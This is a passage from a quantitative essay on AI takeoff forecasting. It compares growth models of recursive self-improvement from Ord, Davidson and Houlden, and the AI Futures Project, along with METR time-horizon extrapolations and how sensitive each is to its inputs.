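At a k of 0.5, the equation gives two days for the tenth doubling, but training runs and safety tests may take longer than that. If a doubling always takes at least a month, the first two take 1.5 and 1.1 months and the other eight take a month each. Ten doublings then take 10.6 months instead of 5.0. With the same minimum and a k of 0.1, they take 11.7 months, so the minimum removes most of the advantage of a stronger loop.

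Davidson and Houlden tried a milder constraint, in which a laboratory spends some of its software gains on shorter training runs. If software previously had to double N times before the pace of progress doubled, it now has to double N + 1 times, and the extra doubling goes into halving the training time. In the example with a k of 0.5, the pace would double after every three doublings of A instead of every two, and ten doublings would take 6.6 months. The constraint made little difference to their own results, but it sets no minimum length for training runs, which can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates.

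A minimum generation time is less restrictive than a minimum doubling time, because A can double several times within one round. The next table keeps r at 2 and β at 0.5, but assumes that new methods help with research only once the next AI system is ready. Until then, research effort stays the same while ideas get harder to find.

| Length of each round | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| No delay | 5.0 months |
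| A quarter of a month | 5.8 months |
| One month | 7.4 months |
| Three months | 10.8 months |

With one-month rounds, A grows 16-fold in the eighth month and about 170-fold in the ninth, but it is still finite at the end of each month.

Li and colleagues prove that a fixed delay also rules out singular growth in a continuous model of this kind, however large r is. If r is above 1, growth still accelerates. With a delay of three months and an r of 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A laboratory that had completed 100 doublings of A would reach 200 about six months later and 400 about six months after that. The proof does not cover a laboratory that also has a feedback loop with no delay.

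### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Ord raises a broader objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). Many models of self-improvement reduce to the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Ord uses k and r differently. His k is a constant that sets the pace, and his r is an exponent equal to 1 + λ − β, which is one plus the k used in the tables above. The two versions of r are easy to confuse because both must be above 1 for growth to be faster than exponential. But with β at 0.5, returns to research of 1.2 correspond to a value of 1.1 for Ord's exponent.

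In this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that this results from the choice of formula, and that with other formulas growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity. Suppose the first doubling takes 1.5 months, the second half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the total time has no limit because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has none.

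This sequence completes ten doublings in 4.4 months, faster than any case in the first table. The case with a k of 0.1 reaches infinity after 22.6 months, but by then this sequence, which never reaches infinity, has completed about 1.7 million doublings. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to its speed over any range that matters in practice.

The corresponding equation makes dA/dt proportional to A × log A. Ord suggests this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn from each other. Kurzweil had earlier preferred this equation to the usual one because it avoids infinity, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord considers it a narrow special case, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily slow growth down. When he divides progress into rounds,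 however, growth normally accelerates without a singularity.

### When rounds add up to a singularity

Ord's theorem concerns a loop in which each round takes some time and adds something to A. Growth is singular if and only if the times of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A can never exceed its starting value plus that sum, even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and A passes every finite level before then.

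Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord compares two loops that illustrate this. The calculation below measures their rounds in months and starts A at 1. In the first loop, round n takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. After four rounds, or 2.1 months, A has 620 digits, but growth is not singular because the generation times have no finite sum.

In the second loop, round n takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. The rounds add up to about 100 months, and A grows without limit in that time, so growth is singular. But after 13.5 months and a million rounds, A has risen by only about 14. By then each round takes around two seconds, and no laboratory could complete a round that quickly if it had to train a model.

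Ord's example of a loop that meets both conditions simplifies a model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). As in Yudkowsky's extrapolation of Moore's Law, the researchers run on the computers they improve. Each round doubles computing speed, so the next round takes half as long. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on. Together the rounds take four years, and computing speed grows without limit.

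Solomonoff's original model used continuous equations. Computing costs were halving every four years, and he assumed that doubling the community of computer scientists would shorten this to two years. Spending on AI enlarged the community, and the same money enlarged it faster as computing became cheaper. He calculated that the model would reach infinity after 4.6 years if a year's spending, at the starting price of computing, bought AI equal to the whole human community. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but expected at least a hundredfold increase in the 11-year case.

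Ord points out that chip progress has needed ever more labour and capital. He thinks singular growth would be very hard to achieve because he expects generation times to reach a minimum.

Ord's theorem also limits what a forecaster can learn from recent data, because both conditions concern infinitely many rounds. Suppose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If this pattern continues, growth accelerates forever without becoming singular, even though the first three months look like the start of a singularity. Ord still counts such measurements as some evidence, but he would also want to know how far and how quickly the generation time can fall.

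### From human speed to machine speed to a ceiling

If each round multiplies capability by a roughly constant factor and generation time has a minimum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
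4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The outcome depends on the assumption that each round multiplies capability. If each round added a fixed amount instead, capability would grow linearly in the third phase.

The ceiling could come from today's type of chip or neural network, which may have a limit far below what physics allows, or from training data that lacks what a system needs to learn some skills. Progress could also stop earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels, and Ord warns against assuming that the result would be a perfect reasoner.

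Forethought's simulation models a ceiling on software efficiency by lowering r by the same amount each time efficiency doubles, until r reaches zero at the ceiling. The next table applies this rule to the example with an r of 2, a λ of 1 and a fivefold speed-up. The ceiling is set 20 doublings away, at about a million times the starting efficiency.

| Doubling | Months with no limits | Months with a ceiling | Months with a ceiling and a one-month floor |
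|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5th | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 10th | 0.07 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 15th | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 18th | 0.004 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 19th | 0.003 | 12 | 12 |
| 20th | 0.002 | 191 | 191 |

In the right-hand column, growth goes through the last three of Ord's phases. It accelerates over the first two doublings, continues at one doubling a month up to the seventeenth, and then slows sharply. The ceiling has little effect at first, as ten doublings take 5.5 months with the ceiling alone and 5.0 without it. The floor delays high capability much more, moving the end of the seventeenth doubling from 7.7 months with the ceiling alone to 17.6 with both limits.

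Nobody knows how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden assume that after full automation it could become a million to 10^16 times as efficient, or 20 to 53 doublings. They estimate that training the first AI able to automate research would take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would bring a gain of that size. They then multiply this by 10,000 to 10 billion for improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material, far more data and freedom from biological constraints.

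They describe much of this as guesswork. The 700-fold saving since GPT-2 covers fewer than ten doublings, so even the lower end of their range goes far beyond the historical record. They also say that their assumption of a steady fall in r could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before software reaches its limit if further gains need enormous experiments, or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of that limit.

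### What continuous equations still do well

Continuous equations are still useful when rounds are short. Ord compares self-improvement to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which a smooth curve describes well enough for most purposes. In the example above, ten doublings take 5.0 months in the continuous equation and 5.8 months with rounds of a quarter of a month. With three-month rounds, the continuous answer is too short by more than half, so a forecaster should compare the length of a round with the doubling time before using a continuous equation.

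A continuous equation can also describe a long stretch of progress well before it fails. Exponential growth, for example, describes a population well until it starts to run out of room. A curve that reaches infinity at a finite date could likewise fit AI progress over many orders of magnitude before some limit took over. Ord thinks most people who use such curves expect them to fail before that date, and suggests treating it as the date by which something missing from the model must take effect.

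Continuous equations also make it easy to see how uncertain inputs affect the result. If k is positive and the initial growth rate is g, the time to infinity is 1/(k × g), so halving k doubles that time. Li and colleagues show that if values of k just above zero are plausible, the average wait is infinite, even though every positive value gives a singularity at a finite date. In an illustration based on a published range for r, the median wait was 17 months if r was above 1, but there was a 15 percent chance of more than five years.

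They also let improvements arrive at random instead of continuously. The threshold for singular growth stays at r = 1, but the model now gives a range of possible dates for the singularity instead of a single date. As the singularity approaches, the expected time left shrinks, and the uncertainty about it shrinks in proportion.

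## Comparing the forecasts of published models

Four published models forecast takeoff from assumptions about cost, gain and feedback. Tom Davidson wrote or co-wrote three of them, and the fourth comes from a group whose earlier estimates he used. Agreement among the four is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be.

### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

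In 2023 Davidson wrote a report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the task and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run the AI workers.

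People earn about half of the world's yearly output of roughly $100 trillion, so a fifth of their work is worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson calls the 20 percent starting point fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving could let AI do 5 percent of that work, and by 50 percent it might already have transformed the economy.

He measures gain by the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three things:

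effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Tom Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He calculated the length of the takeoff in stages, dividing this gap by the speed at which laboratories cross it.

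| Stage of the calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Rough estimate, with growth in human investment only | 8 years |
| The same, with more of the obstacles included | 12 years |
| AI also speeds up research and economic growth | 5 years |
| Median when all the inputs vary | 3 years |

In the first row, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, and the 10,000-fold gap equals four such steps. Growth is faster at first, but slows once the largest training run uses a big share of the world's AI chips. The third row adds feedback. As AI takes over more tasks, research on software and chips speeds up, and a larger economy funds larger training runs. This cuts the takeoff from 12 years to 5.

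The last row is lower partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. For example, if an AI that can do everything needs only slightly more compute than today's largest training run, the gap cannot be 10,000-fold. The simulations also allow for research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

The median takeoff time in simulations of Davidson's model is 2.9 years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5. Davidson's own median was 3 years, but he widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress as well as delays in training and deploying AI. When takeoff is measured on software and chip research tasks instead, the simulated median rises to 4.3 years. This takeoff starts earlier because AI may already do most AI research by the time it can do a fifth of all cognitive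 work.

The result depends heavily on the size of the gap. At the average speed in the first row, a tenfold gap takes two years to cross and a 100-million-fold gap takes 16 years. Davidson had only weak evidence from biology and machine learning to choose between these sizes.

Some of Davidson's other inputs are now out of date. His report's median date for AI able to do every cognitive task was 2043. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduces a competing simulation, compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than he expected, and the updated model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

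Davidson mostly left aside what happens after AI can do all cognitive work. His best guess was that superintelligence would follow in less than a year, because such AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

### Years of progress in a single year

Davidson returned to that later period in 2025 with Tom Houlden, in a simulation for Forethought. The simulation starts when AI has replaced every researcher at an AI company, and holds the company's chips fixed afterwards. Davidson and Houlden ask how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, the company could fit into one year. They don't set a capability level at which the simulation ends.

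A year of progress means roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute, half of it from software and half from more computing power. Three years of such progress separate GPT-2 from ChatGPT. If the company gets no new chips, all of its progress has to come from software, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress.

The simulation's inputs are the initial speed-up of software progress (2-fold to 32-fold), the returns to research (an r of 0.4 to 3.6), the distance to the limits of software (6 to 16 years of progress) and how much researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Running it with many combinations of these inputs gave the following chances.

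| Amount of progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden say their forecasts should be trusted to at most one significant figure. Fitting ten years of AI progress into one year requires returns to stay high for a long time and limits to be far away, which they consider plausible but unlikely. Fitting thirty years into one would require efficiency gains of 30 orders of magnitude, or a new approach that improves AI without much more effective compute.

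Full automation can bring a large speed-up even if r is below 1, because the initial speed-up fades only gradually. The 57 percent chance of three years' progress in one year therefore does not depend entirely on self-sustaining acceleration. The next table shows how much progress the company makes in the first year, calculated from the model's equations with the central value for duplicated effort and a limit 11 years of progress away.

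| Initial speed-up of software | Progress with r at 0.8 | Progress with r at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 8-fold | 2.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 32-fold | 3.6 years | 6.7 years |

With an 8-fold speed-up and an r of 0.8, the company does more than two years' work in one year, even though progress slows from the first day. If the speed-up is only 2-fold and r is 1.2, progress accelerates but barely exceeds the company's pace when its supply of chips was growing.

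Davidson and Houlden's median speed-up of 8 is a cautious guess, chosen because earlier AI may already have made the easier discoveries. Besides their survey and their own 15-fold calculation, they collected several other estimates, and every figure is above 8 except one of 5 for a weaker system. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid takeoff published in April 2025, researchers thought that having a tenth of their compute would slow them by 40 percent, which implies that full automation would speed up software 21-fold. Other researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, and their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up.

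Two people guessed most of these inputs. They acknowledge this weakness, calling the model a "glorified" back-of-the-envelope calculation and warning of "garbage in, garbage out". But they argue that the broad conclusion holds under changes to the model, and that anyone who disagrees can enter other values in an online version.

The first part of this answer works better for the smaller acceleration, three years' progress in one year, than for the larger one, ten years' progress in one year. In a variant where automation arrives gradually, the chance of the smaller acceleration is 59 percent, almost the same as before. But the chance of the larger one rises from 18 to 32 percent, apparently because that variant uses a higher r and more distant limits. Rerunning a model with ranges chosen by the same people also cannot show whether the ranges are right.

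*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* raises a different objection, which more careful estimates would not resolve. In the standard model of automated research, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In the paper's example, some number of first-year computer science students would therefore do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models.

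The objection matters for Davidson and Houlden because they convert every gain in capability into extra copies of the same AI. As a check, they also estimated r from gains in running efficiency alone, which need no such conversion, and got a value between 1 and 2. But their simulation still assumes that more copies can make up for any lack of ability.

### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, builds its model around coding skill, which gets experiments running sooner, and research taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

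Takeoff in this model starts with Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next milestone is AI with research taste equal to that of the company's best human researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. Takeoff ends at artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

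The cost side of the model consists of forecasts in which the leading company's staff and computing power keep growing. To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, the group extrapolates METR's time horizon as effective compute rises and guesses how long a horizon full automation of coding requires. The group expects AI eventually to beat people at software tasks of any length. The horizon would then have to become infinite at some point, so the central forecast assumes that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

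After that milestone, better coding matters less and less, because the company has a limited supply of compute for experiments. Whether progress accelerates then depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the central case, one doubling of effective compute brings 0.248 doublings of taste, and the figure for rising difficulty is 0.315. The next doubling of AI's uplift to research, from taste alone, takes

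2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) = 1.2

times as long as the one before, so this loop slows down. The same calculation gave about 0.7 in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling was much shorter than the last. AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to a new estimate of how quickly taste improves, based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on a variety of other measures.

The estimate is very uncertain. In 38 percent of the December 2025 simulations, research taste alone made each doubling faster than the last. With *TasteVal*'s later measurement of research taste, that share is much higher.

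Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, ran the model with his own inputs and got a 26 percent chance of going from the Automated Coder to ASI in under a year and a 43 percent chance of doing so in under three. He then raised these to 30 and 60 percent because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. After this adjustment, he expects most takeoffs to last less than three years, whereas most of the simulated ones last longer.

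*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the model is the best available but trusts it less on takeoff speed than on when the Automated Coder will arrive. He expected little new evidence on takeoff within a year and thought that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than the input values.

Forecast dates for the Automated Coder have moved earlier during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In a later update, it shortened its timelines again, slightly, and said that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

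### Disputes over the curve and the code

These dates depend heavily on the shape of the time-horizon trend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing a single input, how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper suggests that the time horizon is probably too poorly defined to settle this input, and argues that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range. Its own model uses fewer inputs but does not separate research taste from engineering, so the paper uses it to forecast dates and not takeoff speed.

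Kokotajlo had already conceded much of this. In his version of the model, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034 if the horizon grew exponentially at a steady rate, five years later than with the accelerating curve he preferred. With steady growth at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, it arrived in 2030. He said he would rather extrapolate uplift if someone had run a good study of it every six months for the past few years. He keeps the accelerating curve because steady growth never leads to an AI that beats people at tasks of every length.

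AI Futures Project has also found serious faults in the simpler model it used for *AI 2027*. With median inputs, that model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the newer one forecasts December 2031. A superhuman coder is a stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. It matches a company whose programmers are all as good as its best one, think 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each. The group breaks down the five-year difference between the forecasts as follows.

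| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | About 2 years |
| New values for inputs, mostly about the time horizon | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | About 1 year |

The first row combines two mistakes with a change of judgement. The old model unintentionally left out diminishing returns to software research. If AI doubled the pace of that research, the pace stayed doubled forever, whereas in the Jones equation the boost fades as easy ideas run out. A bug also made the old model overestimate how much AI would help in the years before the milestone. Fixing it accounted for about half of the reduction in that estimate, and a more pessimistic assumption about AI's early usefulness accounted for the rest.

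Lifland says in his defence that he never relied on the model alone. The model's output was December 2028, but he put his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says the scenario was meant to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He grants that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but he sees value in working through specific possibilities.

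Corrections to the model changed the group's forecasts more than new evidence about AI did. Running a simulation thousands of times with different inputs shows how uncertain the forecast is, assuming the equations are right. It does not account for a missing term or a bug, and here those errors shifted the forecasts by years. The percentages from every model in this comparison have the same limitation.

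### Several kinds of research and the money that pays for them

AI could help to improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For instance, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments and more AI workers.

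With a single loop, progress accelerates only if the loop strength is above one. With several sectors, a forecaster needs to know the strength of every link between them. Suppose a one percent improvement in each of two sectors leads to the following further improvements, which are illustrative and allow for rising difficulty.

| Source of the improvement | Further gain in software | Further gain in chips |
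|---|---|---|
| Software, 1% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Chips, 1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Neither sector could sustain acceleration alone, since software's feedback on itself (0.7) and chips' feedback on themselves (0.2) are both below one. If software starts with an extra one percent, the first pass through the network produces a gain of 0.7 percent in software and 0.5 percent in chips. On the second pass, software gains 0.49 percent from itself and 0.30 percent from chips, a total of 0.79 percent. Its gains on the next three passes are 0.82, 0.87 and 0.91 percent. The gains in the two sectors settle into a fixed proportion, after which each pass multiplies both by about 1.05.

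This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table. Growth accelerates if it is above one, as it is here. If software's effect on chips were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the factor would be 0.94 and the gains would die out. The outcome depends on the whole network, so an estimate for software alone can miss an explosion that depends on feedback through chips.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. If a country spends a fixed share of its income on research, a 10 percent rise in income raises the research budget by 10 percent. When people do all the research, much of the extra money may go into higher salaries because researchers are scarce. When AI does part of it, the money can buy chips to run more AI researchers. Automation strengthens the economic loop as well as the technological one. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive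 if the two loops together overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

Another reason to include the economic loop, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that extra output can pay for the compute and data whose scarcity would otherwise stop the research loop. However, they expect the economic loop to be slower.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity within six years. This result does not require robots or AI scientists to take over most of the work outside software first.

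A singularity, where modelled capability becomes infinite, is an unusual end point for a forecast. In the model, capability reaches any finite level that someone might call superintelligence before then, but such equations are least believable just before the singularity.

Bottlenecks are the main challenge to the result. If AI cannot do some essential task, a shortage of people to do it could hold back everything else. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their conclusion if AI automates tasks fast enough. Their conclusion then depends on the pace of automation, but the simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start rather than predicting it.

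### Where the differences come from

| Model | Start | End | What can grow | Result | Most influential assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | Software, chips and training budgets | Median of 2.9 years | Effective compute needed to get from start to end |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI does all AI research | None; it counts progress per year | Software only | 57% chance of three years' progress in one | Initial speed-up |
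| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI can replace all of a company's coders | ASI | Software, chips and staff | 26% chance of less than a year, 43% of less than three | How quickly research taste improves |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | AI does all software research and 5% of other work | Singularity | Several kinds of research, and output | Within six years | Automation advances fast enough to escape bottlenecks |

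Some of the disagreement in the results column arises because the models measure takeoff between different events, so forecasters who expect the same history can report different durations. In a hypothetical timeline, AI can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks in January 2028, replaces a company's coders in January 2029, takes over all AI research in July 2030, can do every cognitive task in January 2031 and reaches ASI in July 2031. Takeoff lasts three years under the 2023 definition, which runs from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. It lasts two and a half years if measured from the Automated Coder to ASI, and one year if measured from the automation of AI research to ASI.

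Other differences come from the input values. One example is the change from 0.7 to 1.2 in the AI Futures Project's models, which define a doubling of uplift in the same way. If the first doubling takes four months and research taste is the only source of progress, five doublings take 11 months at 0.7 and two and a half years at 1.2. Davidson and Houlden roughly compared their results with *AI 2027* and found about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than its median. Better measurements of speed-up and taste could reduce these disagreements.

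A model's structure is harder to settle with data. Davidson and Houlden assume a fixed supply of chips, which they call conservative. With an 8-fold speed-up and an r of 0.8, the company in their model makes 2.1 years of progress in the first year. If its computing power kept growing at the recent pace, that growth would add about half a year, for a total of about 2.6 years, before counting the extra experiments it would allow.

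The models also differ in whether they make a fast takeoff more likely if AI advances soon. In the 2023 model, if full automation needs less compute, the gap to cross is smaller and takes less time to cross. The AI Futures Project's model has a similar link, partly because its builders assumed that coding and research taste tend to improve quickly or slowly together. Kokotajlo is not sure the link is real. He points out that if the breakthrough came late, companies would have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

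The largest structural difference between the models is in how they treat weak returns to software research. In Forethought's simulation, progress with an r of 0.8 slows from the start and eventually levels off. In the model with several sectors, an explosion could still occur with the same weak returns, provided that better chips and higher output feed enough back into research.

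## Comparing a feedback model with a single-trend extrapolation

A feedback model needs inputs that nobody has measured well, whereas extrapolating a single trend needs only data on past progress. The feedback model is therefore worth using only if it provides something the simpler forecast cannot.

### From a 12-hour horizon to a working month

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 percent time horizon of just under 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is about 14 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach it. How long that takes depends on the doubling time. METR published three values for it in January 2026, each based on models from a different starting year onward.

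| Models included | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 748 days | Early 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | Early 2027 |

Growth has been faster in recent years, so a line through the whole period averages slow early growth with fast recent growth. A line that starts later follows the recent pace more closely, but it rests on fewer models, so each has more influence on the slope. METR's confidence interval for the middle row runs from 107 to 161 days, and that range alone moves the forecast by almost seven months.

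Even a few months' difference in the starting point can change the estimated doubling time. METR measured nearly the same time horizon for two versions of GPT-4, 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, which gives a doubling time of 151 days from the first version of GPT-4 and 116 days from the second.

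Extrapolating from very short periods gives extreme results. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days from the six months before February 2026. At that rate, the horizon would have reached one month in the summer of 2026. METR could not have confirmed this then, because its tasks gave unreliable results for horizons above 16 hours.

Some of the steepness since 2024 may come from the measure itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between late 2023 and early 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet,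 with a horizon of 60 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 113 days, longer than the 89 days in the table.

### The correction of March 2026

METR also changed the starting point of the forecast. Until 3 March 2026, its procedure for fitting success curves penalised steep ones, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve tends to cross the 50 percent line at a longer task length if the model is strong and at a shorter one if it is weak. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected older ones less (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

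The lower starting point adds 0.27 doublings to the forecast, which is 24 days if the doubling time is 89 days and 54 days if it is 197 days. The correction also flattens the trend slightly, because it lowered the figures for recent models more than those for older ones. The three doubling times in the table date from before the correction.

Other reasonable choices would have moved the starting point further. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and without them the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is 7 hours and 11 minutes. Starting there would delay the one-month horizon by 66 to 145 days. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at the optimisation problems among them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that the doubling time still matters more than the starting point for long-range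 forecasts. An error in the starting point shifts every date by the same amount, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling.

### What the trend takes for granted

The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to see how much each input may have contributed to a trend. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency (A) affect a model's score only through effective compute, then

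ECI points per year = 6.5 × (growth rate of A + growth rate of training compute)

with both growth rates as natural logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly rise in A, and training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Using 4.5 for the latter gives

6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5) = 6.5 × (1.10 + 1.50) = 16.9

This is close to the observed pace. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The rise from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is about 16 points a year.

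Extending the line assumes that both inputs keep growing at these rates. The next table shows what happens if one of them changes.

| Assumption | Growth of A | Growth of training compute | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs keep growing | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 16.9 |
| Training compute stops growing | 3-fold | None | 7.1 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing too | 1.3-fold | None | 1.8 |
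| A grows at the highest estimate for the whole training process | 10-fold | 4.5-fold | 24.7 |

The second row is the usual estimate of what happens if compute stops growing, but it is probably too optimistic. The same chip shortage would also affect experiments, which make up about 70 percent of research spending at the two Chinese developers with published accounts. In the third row, only staff keep growing, at 2.5-fold a year with a weight of 30 percent, and the returns to research are 1. Progress would take time to fall that far, since A adjusts slowly to a change in research effort.

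The agreement in the first row is weak evidence for the inputs, because the bottom row uses another published estimate, tenfold algorithmic progress, and overshoots the observed pace by more than half. With a multiplier of 6.5, a pace of 14 to 16 points implies that A grows only 1.9- to 2.6-fold a year. If tenfold growth is right, the multiplier has to be about 4 to match that pace.

The figure of 6.5 is uncertain because Cunningham and colleagues took it from a regression of ECI on the logarithm of training compute across many models. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and to use better algorithms, so the figure may include gains that came from algorithms. Suppose one more unit of log compute adds 5 points, but in the data it usually comes with 0.3 units of log A. The regression coefficient would then be 5 × 1.3, or 6.5. With the true value of 5, the first row of the table would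 give 13 points a year and the second 5.5. The feedback needed for self-sustaining acceleration would also rise, from about 15 percent more research effort per ECI point to 20 percent.

### A trend that bends with compute

A forecaster can allow for changing inputs without modelling feedback. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for METR's measure. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. Once growth is steady, their model gives

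growth rate of the horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute

Here s is the elasticity of the horizon to training compute, and r is the returns to research. The 1 stands for the direct effect of larger training runs, and r for the better algorithms that come from more experiments. If s and r are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14 months.

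To test whether s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same training methods. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two families.

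In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute keeps growing at nearly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With these projections, the equation gives 2033 as the year when the horizon at 50 percent reliability reaches one month, while extending the trend gives 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because models reach harder milestones later, so more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower compute growth.

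In one check, they added human researchers to the model, which changed the result only slightly. Halving the growth rate of compute then cut the growth rate of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. Another check had a larger effect. When they let the benefit of extra compute shrink as models get larger, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

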